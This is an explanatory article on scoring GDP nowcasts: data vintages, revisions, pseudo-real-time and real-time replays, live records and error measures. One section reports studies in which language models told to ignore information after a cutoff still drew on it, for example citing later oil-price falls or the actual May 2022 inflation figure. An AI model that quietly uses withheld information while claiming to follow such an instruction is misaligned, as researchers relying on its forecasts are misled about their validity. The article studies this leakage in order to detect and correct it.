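# Scoring nowcasts in pseudo-real time: RMSE, MAE, maximum error and the effect of data revisions

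## Nowcasts, data releases and vintages

A nowcast is an estimate, made before the first official release, of an economic figure for the current or just-ended period. Most nowcasts are of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. GDP is the broadest measure of an economy and one of the slowest to appear, so forecasters estimate it from data that arrive sooner, such as retail sales, employment, factory output and business surveys.

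Forecasters choose among nowcasting models by working out what each model would have estimated on earlier dates, subtracting the nowcast from the published figure, and summarising the errors in a score. The usual scores are the root mean squared error, the mean absolute error and sometimes the largest single error. Statistical offices keep revising the published figures, in some cases for decades, so both the data that go into the model and the figure it is scored against depend on which edition of the statistics the tester uses, which in most tests is the latest one.

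Nowcasts are useful because they estimate GDP growth before official figures are available. The last quarter of 2026 began on 1 October, and its first official GDP figure is due four months later, around the end of January 2027. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model already had an estimate of 2.9% growth for the quarter on 25 November.

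### The US release calendar

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, publishes three estimates for each quarter: an advance estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at about 60 days and a third at about 90 (BEA, 2026). It also publishes an annual update each autumn and a comprehensive update, or benchmark revision, about every five years.

BEA can publish the advance estimate early because it uses partial survey results and fills the gaps with trend projections (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*). The second and third estimates replace some of these projections with more complete survey data. According to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023), annual updates add major annual data sources and generally reopen at least the five most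 recent years for revision, while benchmark revisions also change concepts and methods. The annual update of 30 September 2026 reopened every quarter from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026.

Releases can be delayed. After the federal government shutdown of October and November 2025, BEA did not publish its first estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 until 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended (*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)*, 2025). BEA also moved the third estimate for the fourth quarter from 27 March into April. A pseudo-real-time exercise that assumes the normal 30-day delay through that winter will use figures that had not yet been published.

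### Periods and vintages

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. Here y(t,v) denotes the figure for period t in vintage v. The table shows US real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growth by period and vintage. Each column is a month-end vintage, and first releases are in bold.

| Period t | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025Q4 | **1.4** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
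| 2026Q1 | – | **2.0** | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2026Q2 | – | – | **1.5** | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2026Q3 | – | – | – | – | **3.4** | 4.3 |
| 2026Q4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The numbers are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The formula is 100 × [(Y(t,v) / Y(t−1,v))⁴ − 1], where Y is the level of output. The 3.4% in the October column corresponds to growth of 0.8% within the quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Annualizing makes revisions to US growth look about four times as large as they would in a country that reports plain quarterly rates.

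Each row holds the successive figures for one quarter, and each column holds the figures available on a given date. The first releases run down the diagonal, and the right-hand column is the latest vintage. A revision is a later figure minus an earlier one in the same row. For 2026Q3 the revision is 4.3 − 3.4 = 0.9 percentage points, which BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to investment and consumer spending.

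The other rows were also revised, both up and down. For 2025Q4, the second estimate was 0.7 point lower than the first, as Quartz reported, and the third was another 0.2 point lower, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). By late November, growth for that quarter was down to 0.2%, according to figures charted in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Growth in 2026Q1 was first estimated at 2.0%, then lowered to 1.6% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) and raised to 2.1% in June (BEA, 2026). The September annual update raised it again, to 2.5%, and raised 2026Q2 from 1.5% to 2.2%, according to BEA's September release of third estimates.

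The dashes mark where GDP stops in each vintage, and other series stop at different dates. On 30 September 2026, GDP data ran only to the second quarter, but BEA published consumer spending for August that same day (BEA, 2026). Someone nowcasting 2026Q3 that evening had two of the quarter's three months of spending, interest rates up to that day, and no GDP figure for the quarter. Forecasters call this uneven end of a data set the ragged edge, and a nowcasting model has to handle it every time it runs.

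### The first quarter of 1977

The table covers nine months, but a single figure can change much more over longer periods. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, tracked an extreme case, US output growth for 1977Q1, through 23 years of vintages.

| Vintage | Growth in 1977Q1, % at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| May 1977 (first release) | 5.2 |
| August 1977 | 7.5 |
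| August 1978 | 7.3 |
| August 1979 | 8.9 |
| February 1981 | 9.6 |
| August 1982 | 8.9 |
| February 1986 | 5.6 |
| February 1992 | 6.0 |
| February 1996 | 5.3 |
| May 1997 | 4.9 |
| May 2000 | 5.0 |

A nowcast of 5.2% would have had an error of zero against the first release, 4.4 points against the 1981 vintage and −0.2 points against the 2000 vintage.

Revisions to data for the later 1970s were unusually large, which Stark and Croushore attribute to sharp changes in relative prices in those years, especially the price of oil. Statisticians then measured real output at the prices of one fixed base year, so choosing a new base year changed the weight of oil and every other product, and therefore past growth rates. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) records that the base year moved from 1972 to 1982 in December 1985. Growth falls from 8.9% to 5.6% in the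 next vintage in the table, so the new base year probably explains a good part of the drop.

### Why the figures change

Late source data are the most common cause of revisions. Tax records and full business surveys take years to collect. For example, the 2026 annual update was the first to use corporate tax tabulations for 2023, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

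Seasonal factors are another source of revisions. Statisticians remove regular patterns such as Christmas shopping, and they re-estimate those patterns as more years of data come in. The changes have to cancel out over a year, so they shift growth between quarters without altering the annual total much. They can still be large for a single quarter. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, cites work in which revisions to the seasonal factors sometimes exceeded revisions to the unadjusted figures.

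Definitions and methods also change. The headline measure of US output switched from gross national product to GDP around the start of 1992. The gap between the two tends to keep the same sign, so vintages from before and after the switch differ systematically. Smaller changes are frequent. In 2026, for example, BEA replaced its price index for deflating spending on legal services because the old one had begun to move erratically.

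The fourth cause is a new base year. Since 1996 BEA has used chain weighting, which updates the price weights continually, so a new base year no longer affects growth rates, though it still changes every level in the series.

Forecasters could have predicted some of these revisions, which economists call noise, but not others, which they call news. Revisions have no fixed end date. In Croushore's example, estimated growth in real consumer spending for 1973Q2 fell from 0.8% in the first release to −1.3% in July 1982, then rose to −0.2% in December 2003, thirty years after the quarter.

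### Growth rates and base years

Computing growth from the first published level of output for each quarter gives the wrong rate when the base year changes, because the levels come from different vintages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last vintage on the old base has an index of 120.0 for the first quarter, and that the next vintage, on a new base, has 100.0 for the first quarter and 101.0 for the second. Growth within the new vintage is 1.0%. Dividing the first published levels, 101.0 by 120.0, gives a fall of 15.8% that is due entirely to the change of base.

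Changes of base year alter real output figures even more. In Croushore's table of vintages, US output for 1947Q1 is 306.4 billion dollars in the November 1965 vintage and 1,570.5 billion in the November 2007 vintage.

Mixing vintages distorts growth rates even when the base year doesn't change. The first published level for 1965Q3 was 609.1. By the February 1966 vintage, three months later, BEA's predecessor office had revised it to 613.0 and published 621.7 for 1965Q4. Within that vintage, output grew by 1.4% in the quarter (621.7/613.0). Dividing the two first releases (621.7/609.1) gives 2.1%, because the ratio also includes the revision to 1965Q3. Both levels in a growth rate must therefore come from the same vintage, which is why v appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula above.

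### The usual size of US revisions

Revisions within the first three months are moderate. In its October 2023 comparison, BEA found that the average absolute revision to real GDP growth for 1996 to 2022 was 0.5 percentage point from the advance to the second estimate and 0.6 from the advance to the third. In its newer review, covering 2000 to 2024, BEA found an average of 0.52 from the advance to the third estimate and reported that these revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014.

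Fixler and colleagues also use past revisions to calculate a likely range. Revisions from the advance to the second estimate had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so about 90% of them should fall between −0.87 and +1.07 points if they are normally distributed. The November 2026 revision of 0.9 point was large but within that range.

Over the long run the numbers roughly double. Fixler and colleagues compared each early estimate for 1999 to 2022 with the latest vintage and found these average absolute revisions:

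| Early estimate | Average absolute revision to latest vintage | Average revision, sign kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1.21 | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| Second | 1.18 | −0.08 | 1.50 |
| Third | 1.19 | −0.17 | 1.50 |

The third estimate was hardly closer to the latest vintage than the advance estimate. Most of the revision comes later, with the annual and benchmark updates. The period includes the pandemic, which made revisions more volatile, and we cannot infer from the recent improvement in the early estimates how far the same quarters will be revised at the next benchmark. The first line of the table matters most for scoring because it shows that a nowcaster who predicted every advance estimate exactly would still have missed the latest vintage by 1.2 points on average.

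The components of GDP are revised more than the total, which is a problem for models that build GDP up from its parts. The average absolute revision from the advance estimate to the latest was 1.08 percentage points for consumer spending and 4.69 for private investment.

BEA regards its early figures as reliable, and the record broadly supports this. Its current quarterly estimates correctly showed the direction of real GDP 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to occur when growth is close to zero. In BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), the average revision was only 0.3 point, but 2022Q2 was revised from a 0.6% fall to a 0.3% rise. Fixler and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for all such comparisons because nobody observes the true value of GDP. The latest vintage is based on better information than earlier ones, but it is also an estimate.

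### Where the vintages are

An old vintage can be rebuilt only if someone kept the data. The best-known archive is the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's real-time data set, which Croushore and Stark put online in 1999. It has a snapshot for the middle of every quarter since November 1965, and each snapshot of output runs back to 1947. By 2001 the data had taken eight years to collect, largely because old publications printed revised figures without saying when they had become available. The data set now also has monthly vintages that follow the advance, second and third estimates. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) uses the data set to test whether GDP announcements can date recessions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs another public archive, ALFRED, which stores dated vintages of a wide range of economic series.

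Other countries have less vintage data. When Croushore surveyed the field in 2008, the Bank of England's vintages began in 1990, the OECD's in 1999, and a euro-area set with somewhat restricted access in 2001. For many other countries, individual researchers had assembled small collections that outsiders could not easily get, and many of these stopped growing when the researcher finished the project. Rebuilding a nowcast also requires more than GDP vintages. A model that uses thirty monthly indicators needs the old figures for all thirty, and where those are missing the tester has to use revised data.

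## Pseudo-real-time, real-time and live evaluation

A pseudo-real-time evaluation is a replay that uses revised data in place of missing vintages. It reproduces the release dates, but not the figures people saw on those dates. A real-time evaluation uses the old vintages. A live record contains nowcasts stored when they were made, so it needs no replay.

### The pseudo-real-time procedure

The tester works through these steps:

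1. Download the latest vintage of every series, and note how long after the end of a period each series usually appears.
2. Choose a past date.
3. Delete every figure that was not yet out on that date.
4. Estimate the model's parameters on the remaining data.
5. Run the model on the same data and store its nowcast for the quarter.
6. Move the date forward by a week, a month or a quarter, and repeat the deletion, the estimation and the nowcast until the evaluation period ends.
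7. Score the stored nowcasts against the published figures.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes pseudo-real-time evaluation as the usual way to test macroeconomic forecasting models, both statistical and theory-based. Many testers use an expanding estimation sample, which always starts in the same early quarter and gains one quarter each time the forecast date moves forward.

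The deletion step reproduces the ragged edge. Let V be the latest vintage and d(i) the publication delay of series i, counted from the last day of period t. The data set for date s is then

{ y(i,t,V) : t + d(i) ≤ s }.

On 15 July 2026, for example, a 30-day delay removes GDP for 2026Q2, which ended on 30 June, and keeps GDP for 2026Q1. Consumer spending has a similar delay, so the April and May figures are kept and the June figure is removed. Fixed delays are a simplification and fail in cases like the 2025 shutdown. Stark and Croushore describe a cruder kind of exercise, in which the researcher takes the latest data and stops at the quarter before the one to be forecast.

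### The same replay with vintages

In a real-time evaluation, the data set for date s is { y(i,t,s) }, meaning every series as it stood on that date. The tester loads that vintage from the archive and doesn't need to delete anything, because the vintage contains only figures published by then and already reflects irregular delays. The parameters are also estimated on the history in that vintage, with its old base year, definitions and seasonal factors. The tester chooses the dates, runs the model and moves forward as before. To score the nowcasts, the tester must choose which published figure counts as the outcome, and many use an early release.

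The GDP figures for 2026 show the difference. Suppose a model predicts growth as 1.0 plus half the previous quarter's growth, and the tester wants its nowcast of 2026Q2 as of 15 July 2026.

| | Pseudo-real-time | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026Q1 in the data set, % | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Nowcast for 2026Q2, % | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Outcome, % | 2.2 (latest vintage) | 1.5 (first release) |
| Error, percentage points | −0.05 | −0.55 |

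The pseudo-real-time replay uses the 2.5% that BEA published in September, more than two months after the nowcast. But most of the gap between the two errors comes from the outcome used for scoring. Against the latest figure of 2.2%, the real-time nowcast would have missed by only 0.15 point. If the model's parameters were estimated, the 1.0 and the one half would also differ between the two columns.

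### Diebold's four designs

*Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (Diebold, 2022) describes four evaluation designs, from least to most credible. The table lists the information each design gives the model that a forecaster at the time could not have had.

| Design | Diebold's name | Name used here | Later revisions | Parameters fitted to later periods | Later choice of variables and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
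| Full sample, final data | none | full-sample | yes | yes | yes |
| Expanding sample, final data | none | pseudo-real-time, if it imitates publication delays | yes | no | yes |
| Expanding sample, vintage data | "Pseudo Real Time" | real-time | no | no | yes |
| Nowcasts recorded at the time | "Real Time" | live record | no | no | no |

Re-estimating on an expanding sample keeps data for later quarters out of the parameter estimates. But in final data, the figures for earlier quarters include revisions made years afterwards, so the estimates still reflect some information that was unavailable at the time.

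Diebold uses "pseudo real time" for a replay with genuine vintages, while most nowcasting papers use it for a replay with final data and imitated publication delays. The second usage dates back at least to McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), whose *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* applied the term to forecasts from the latest revised data. In forecasting more generally, "pseudo out-of-sample" covers any retrospective simulation, with either kind of data. Readers therefore have to check which data a "pseudo-real-time RMSE" is based on. Here, "pseudo-real-time" always means final data with imitated delays, "real-time" means vintage data, and what Diebold calls "real time" is called a live record.

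Diebold calls both designs with final data clearly unsatisfactory. He says most economists regard the replay with vintage data as the gold standard, but few carry it out because it is tedious and the vintages are often missing. He thinks even this standard is too low.

### Hindsight in the choice of model

Diebold argues that using the right vintages recreates only part of a forecaster's situation at the time. Statistical practice changes, including how forecasters treat outliers and breaks, how often they re-estimate, and what they do after a benchmark revision. Forecasters also learn from economic experience, dropping indicators that failed and adding ones that would have worked. A model built today therefore applies today's methods even when it is run on the vintages of 2007. A replay also leaves out the software bugs, late runs and plain mistakes that occur in real forecasting.

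*Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) proposes a neural network that compresses hundreds of economic series into a few common factors, and tests it on US data in what the paper calls a "fully real-time" exercise. The network's root mean squared error was up to about 15% lower than that of the benchmarks, which included a standard factor model. The exercise used genuine data vintages, but forecasters could not have used this network before 2020, and its large data set follows a selection of series that two economists published in 2016.

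The effect of hindsight on a pseudo-real-time test depends on the kind of hindsight. A better estimation algorithm developed since the test period will also be available for future nowcasts, so using it in the test does not distort the estimate of the model's future accuracy. It only makes the comparison unfair when the model is scored against people who forecast at the time without it. Choosing indicators because they fell before the 2008 crisis can overstate future accuracy, because the next recession may look nothing like that one.

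Choosing among many models on the same history also produces good scores by luck. Suppose a researcher tries twenty equally good models, and chance moves each model's measured RMSE with a standard deviation of 5%. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of the twenty will on average look about 9% better than a typical one. Nowcasting models share many indicators, so their scores tend to move together and the effect is smaller. It is just as likely to appear on vintage data as on revised data.

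Stark and Croushore saw the same problem twenty years before Diebold and drew a milder conclusion. They wrote that a developer who tests a new model against past forecasts has two advantages, knowing how the economy turned out and having revised data. They thought little could be done about the first, which comes with the progress of knowledge, so they concentrated on the second, which can be removed by using data vintages. This is sensible, but it leaves the first advantage unmeasured. Holding back the last few years of data until the model is final would reduce that advantage somewhat, although anyone who builds a model in 2026 still knows what happened in 2020.

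### The index of leading indicators

The US index of leading economic indicators is the standard example of variables chosen after the fact. It combines about ten monthly series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. The compilers occasionally change the list, and the historical index then contains series they chose partly for how those series had behaved in earlier recessions.

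Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index using the values available at the time. Earlier studies had used either an equation fitted to the whole sample or out-of-sample errors from an equation fitted to part of it. In the real-time test the index did not help to predict industrial production, although the revised historical version did. Diebold and Rudebusch suggested that changes in the index's composition probably caused the difference. Stark and Croushore agreed, and said that the indicators neither indicate nor lead in real time.

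McGuckin and Ozyildirim tested this explanation by comparing forecasts from the index as published, whose list of components changed over time, with forecasts from versions that kept one list throughout. All the forecasts used vintage data, so they differed mainly in the choice of components. If the compilers had picked the new components to fit history, the new list should have forecast the years before its adoption unusually well.

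The available vintages allowed this comparison for only one change of list, in 1996, within a period from 1989 to 2002. The target was growth in the coincident index, a monthly measure that combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. McGuckin and Ozyildirim forecast it one, three and six months ahead, and found that the leading index improved on an equation that used only the target's own past. This held across a broad range of models, even with the changing list. They concluded that changes in composition do not explain the poor real-time results of 1991.

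McGuckin and Ozyildirim also reviewed the reasons for past changes and found that most were practical. The compilers dropped an index of business formation when its source discontinued it in the 1970s, and a series of sensitive materials prices after its quality deteriorated. However, the 1996 list removed two false recession signals from the historical index, which improves the fit to the past, and McGuckin and Ozyildirim concede that they cannot rule out selection altogether.

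Their result deserves some weight, but it does not settle the matter. McGuckin and Ozyildirim worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index. They also used a different target and a later period than Diebold and Rudebusch, who had forecast industrial production in levels and first differences. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that the index had significant real-time predictive power for growth in industrial production, one to six months ahead, between 1989 and 2009. It also reports that combining vintage data for the index with final data for past industrial production can hide this power. A test that mixes vintages for some predictors with revised figures for others can therefore give a worse answer than a test that uses either kind of data throughout.

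The 1991 study remains good evidence that an indicator can perform well on revised data but poorly on the data available at the time. Its evidence that the choice of variables caused the poor performance is much weaker than commonly believed.

### Live records

Diebold's remedy is to score only nowcasts produced and permanently stored at the time. Few of these exist. His 2022 paper uses the example of the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index, which he helped design and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. The index estimates the pace of US economic activity day by day from six series, including weekly jobless claims and quarterly GDP. The Bank released the first vintage on 5 December 2008 and has since updated the index about eight times a month, generally within two hours of new data.

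The real-time index was erratic in spring 2020. Weekly jobless claims rose from 0.2 to 0.3 million in mid-March, a large increase by historical standards, but the index did not move because the model treated the rise as measurement error. The index plunged after the claims reports of 26 March and 2 April, then climbed almost back to zero, its value for average growth, by 7 May. It fell again after the next day's employment report, and the return to growth became obvious only with the report of 5 June. The 26 June vintage shows one smooth trough over the same months, with the low point in early April and positive growth in the first half of May.

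Someone with the same vintages and code could presumably reproduce the untidy path, but the stored record also guarantees that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the pandemic. This guarantee is valuable because the temptation to adjust is strong. Diebold notes that the model may have smoothed too much in March 2020, pushing down its estimates for January and February as well. A developer in 2021 could correct this, replay 2020 on genuine vintages, and report better results than any model running in March 2020 had achieved.

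The main weakness of live records is that they are short. The ADS record began near the end of one recession and by 2022 contained only one more. A quarterly GDP nowcast produces forty errors in ten years. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the RMSE is about 11% of its value. A new model has no live record, and its developer cannot wait ten years to evaluate it.

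The models also change while the record grows. The Bank's version of the ADS index uses different indicators and treats the trend differently from the prototypes that Diebold and his co-authors published in 2009 and 2010. A live record such as this one or that of the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow shows how well an institution has nowcast over the years, but its score applies to the current model only if the model has stayed much the same. For choosing between two models today, a replay with data vintages is often more useful despite its hindsight, because both models run unchanged through the same quarters.

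The ADS record is also limited as a test of accuracy because the index estimates a quantity that no statistical office publishes, so there is no published outcome against which to calculate its error. Diebold compares the index with its later vintages and with the official recession dates.

### Language models and later training data

Pre-trained models reintroduce a form of hindsight that econometricians thought they had dealt with. A developer fits such a model once, on a very large body of text or numbers, and users apply it without re-estimating it. If the training data run to 2024 and the user asks for a nowcast of 2019, the model's parameters already reflect five years of data that a forecaster in 2019 did not have. Deleting later figures from the input does not change the parameters. The exercise is then close to Diebold's full-sample design, even if every figure in the input comes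 from the right vintage.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, set two separate conditions for a nowcast made on date t. The input must end by t, and so must the training data. Ordinary nowcasting replays meet the second condition automatically because they re-estimate the model at every step.

Researchers who use large language models in replays usually try to exclude later information by telling the model what date it is and asking it to ignore everything after that. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) compared inflation forecasts from Google's PaLM with those from a survey of professional forecasters for 2019 to 2023. PaLM had the lower mean squared error in most years and at almost all horizons. The paper describes PaLM's forecasts as in-sample.

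Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, tested one model both live and in replay. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo every hour for its estimate of US consumer price inflation in the current month and the following twelve. In October 2025, they made the same request for past dates from January 2019 to April 2024, with the usual instruction to ignore later information. OpenAI had announced the model with knowledge up to April 2023, though another of its pages gives December 2023. They compared the model's estimates with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's inflation nowcast.

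| | Replay, Jan 2019–Apr 2023 | Replay, May 2023–Apr 2024 | Live, May 2024–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

Inflation was much calmer in the later periods, so the ratio of GPT-4 Turbo's RMSE to the Cleveland Fed's is more informative than the errors themselves. Calculated from the square roots of the mean squared errors, this ratio was 1.5 in the period GPT-4 Turbo's training data covered, 3.6 in the rest of the replay and 2.7 live. The model's relative accuracy worsened when its training data ended, not when the test switched from replay to live queries. Revisions cannot explain much of this change, because statisticians revise consumer prices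 far less than GDP.

These ratios are rough. The last two columns cover only 12 and 14 months, and the Cleveland Fed's errors in them were so small that minor changes would move the ratio a lot. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model and had no internet access in this experiment. When Alam and colleagues gave it search results, its forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate. Their table is better evidence about replays than about how well current language models can forecast.

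They also found a clear case of leakage. As of May 2021, US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. When asked to forecast May 2022 inflation as of that date, GPT-4 Turbo answered 8.6% in 17.5% of the daily forecasts. The published figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

### Blended vintages and release dates

For GDP, a language model may also have read several published figures for the same quarter. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US GDP growth, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. They then regressed the answers for 1980 to 2019 on the first release and the fully revised figure, with weights constrained to sum to one.

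| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The model's answers blended the first-published and revised figures, whichever was requested. With the weights in the top row, it would give about 1.7% for a quarter first published at 1.5% and later revised to 2.2%, a figure that belongs to no vintage. An evaluation that relies on the model's memory for past GDP would be neither real-time nor pseudo-real-time.

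Crane and colleagues also looked for leakage from later quarters. They told the model to use no data from after the quarter it was estimating, then tested whether its error for that quarter was related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If the model used no later information, there should be no relation. They found none in a plain regression. After controlling for current and past growth and for the expected part of next quarter's growth, they found that a one-point surprise raised the model's estimate by 0.16 point in the data from 1990 on (excluding 2020) and by 0.27 point in 1960–1989. The same regression over the whole period, 1960–2024, showed no significant effect. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it depends on the professional forecasts being close to efficient.

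The model could not reproduce the ragged edge reliably either. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a figure that was not yet out. For consumer prices, the worst indicator, this happened on fewer than 7% of days, but the mistakes for different indicators fell on different days and added up. The model more often made the opposite mistake of naming an old figure when a newer one was out. Rewording the question for consumer prices reduced these stale answers but increased the premature ones.

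Nowcasters can avoid both problems by putting the correct data vintages into the prompt, but this does not remove what the model memorized in training about what happened next. A newer model that recalls its training data more accurately might mix vintages less, but it would also recall the outcome better.

### Checks on leakage

Eliseev and Seleznev, at the Bank of Russia, devised a simple test of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later information. They gave it the interest rate, GDP growth and inflation from a real past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they gave it the same numbers with the date changed to February 2030. Both prompts instructed the model to disregard everything after a cutoff three years before the real date. If the model follows this instruction, changing the date should not change the forecast.

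Three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, were used to run 100 forecasts with each label for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. For all three models and all three variables, the forecasts with real and fake dates differed by more than chance would explain. The gaps were widest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008 with their real date, the models mostly described the start of a recession. When the same statistics were labelled 2030, the models put more emphasis on inflation. In a second test, with the cutoff moved up to the forecast date, Qwen3 Instruct cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009 in a forecast supposedly written in August 2008.

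A failed test does not prove leakage, since a model might just react to dates. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts across different future dates. The differences were usually much smaller than those between real and fake dates, but for some of Qwen3's growth and inflation forecasts they were about as large. The forecasts were for a year ahead, and the effect may be smaller in nowcasts whose prompts include more current data.

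Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure a language model's memory by giving it only a company and a date and estimating from its answers how likely it is to have memorized the outcome. This measure is clearly positive within the training period and drops to practically zero right after the cutoff. For both stock returns and companies' capital spending, the forecasts had more predictive power where the memory measure was high, but this link was no longer significant after the cutoff.

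The cleanest remedy is to evaluate the model only on quarters after its release, which in effect gives a short live record. Eliseev and Seleznev agree but point out that too few macroeconomic figures have appeared since these models came out to judge them with confidence.

### Models with dated training

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only text and data that existed by that date. Evidence from such models shows that training on later data does not always artificially improve the score.

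Language models' forecasts mostly perform better in tests when the models have read text from after the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text available at the forecast date with versions that have read later text, using the forecasts to trade. With later text, the average return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for one model and from 29.6 to 32.7 for another. One family of models that performed weakly overall showed no such gain.

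Chen and colleagues found the reverse for models trained on numbers. They used five sets of time-series models, each with a separate version for every year, to forecast stock returns in the United States and 13 other markets one to twelve months ahead. They kept the input the same and changed only the end date of the training data. With US training data, versions trained on later years had higher mean squared errors than correctly dated ones in 18 of the 20 US combinations of model and horizon. An extra year of training data lowered the average error by 0.72% of the benchmark's mean squared error if it came before the forecast date, but raised it by 5.65% if it ran past that date.

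This result is plausible because the numerical models learned general patterns from the daily returns of individual companies, and the patterns of later years may not suit earlier ones. A language model, by contrast, can store a sentence that gives the inflation rate for May 2022. Models trained on companies worldwide did slightly better on US returns with later data, by a median of 1.37%, so the sign of the effect also depended on the training data. These figures are for financial returns, which are much harder to predict than GDP, so they do not carry over to nowcasts.

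Chen and colleagues consider a replay that breaks the information constraint invalid, even if later training data make the model score worse. They ask researchers to document the end date of the training data separately from that of the input. Even with correct dates, some hindsight remains because, as they note, nobody had these model architectures or the released parameters on the historical forecast dates.

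## Root mean squared error and mean absolute error

Replays and live records both produce a list of errors, one for each quarter. The root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) of that list can rank the same models differently.

### Definitions and units

The error e(t) is the outcome for quarter t minus the nowcast. Over n quarters:

- Mean error: ME = (1/n) × Σ e(t)
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) × Σ |e(t)|
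- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ e(t)²]

Mean error (ME) averages the errors with their signs, so positive and negative errors offset each other. A negative ME means the nowcasts were too high on average. MAE averages the absolute errors. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. Taking the square root of that average restores the original units.

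For GDP growth those units are percentage points, and the size of the score depends on how the country expresses growth. Suppose a nowcaster knows output in the first three quarters of a year exactly and overestimates growth within the fourth quarter by 0.1 point. The same mistake can appear as any of these errors:

| Growth rate | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter on third quarter | −0.1 |
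| The same, at an annual rate | about −0.4 |
| Fourth quarter on fourth quarter of the previous year | about −0.1 |
| Whole year on whole previous year | about −0.025 |

An RMSE of 0.3 for plain quarterly growth is roughly equivalent to an RMSE of 1.2 for annualized growth, but annualizing hardly ever changes the ranking of models.

Businesses often divide each error by the outcome and report a percentage. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists four surveys of business practice, and in three of them between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors. Percentage errors do not work for GDP growth, which is often close to zero. A nowcast of 1.0% for US growth in 2025Q4 would have an error of 400% against the latest figure of 0.2%.

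### Bias and variance

Each error equals the mean error plus a deviation from it. If we square this sum and average over all quarters, the cross term drops out because the deviations average zero, which leaves

RMSE² = ME² + (1/n) × Σ [e(t) − ME]².

The squared RMSE is thus the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. MAE has no equally simple split.

In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) calculated the mean error (ME) and RMSE of US forecasts by the Federal Reserve, other government bodies and private economists for 1996 to 2015. For forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate 13 quarters ahead, the ME was −1.80 percentage points and the RMSE was 2.63. Bias made up 47% of the squared RMSE (3.24 of 6.92), and without it the RMSE would have been 1.92. For current-year GDP growth, forecast in the fourth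 quarter, the ME was −0.19 and the RMSE was 0.88, so bias made up about 5% of the squared RMSE. These shares are approximate because the ME and RMSE are both averages over several forecasters.

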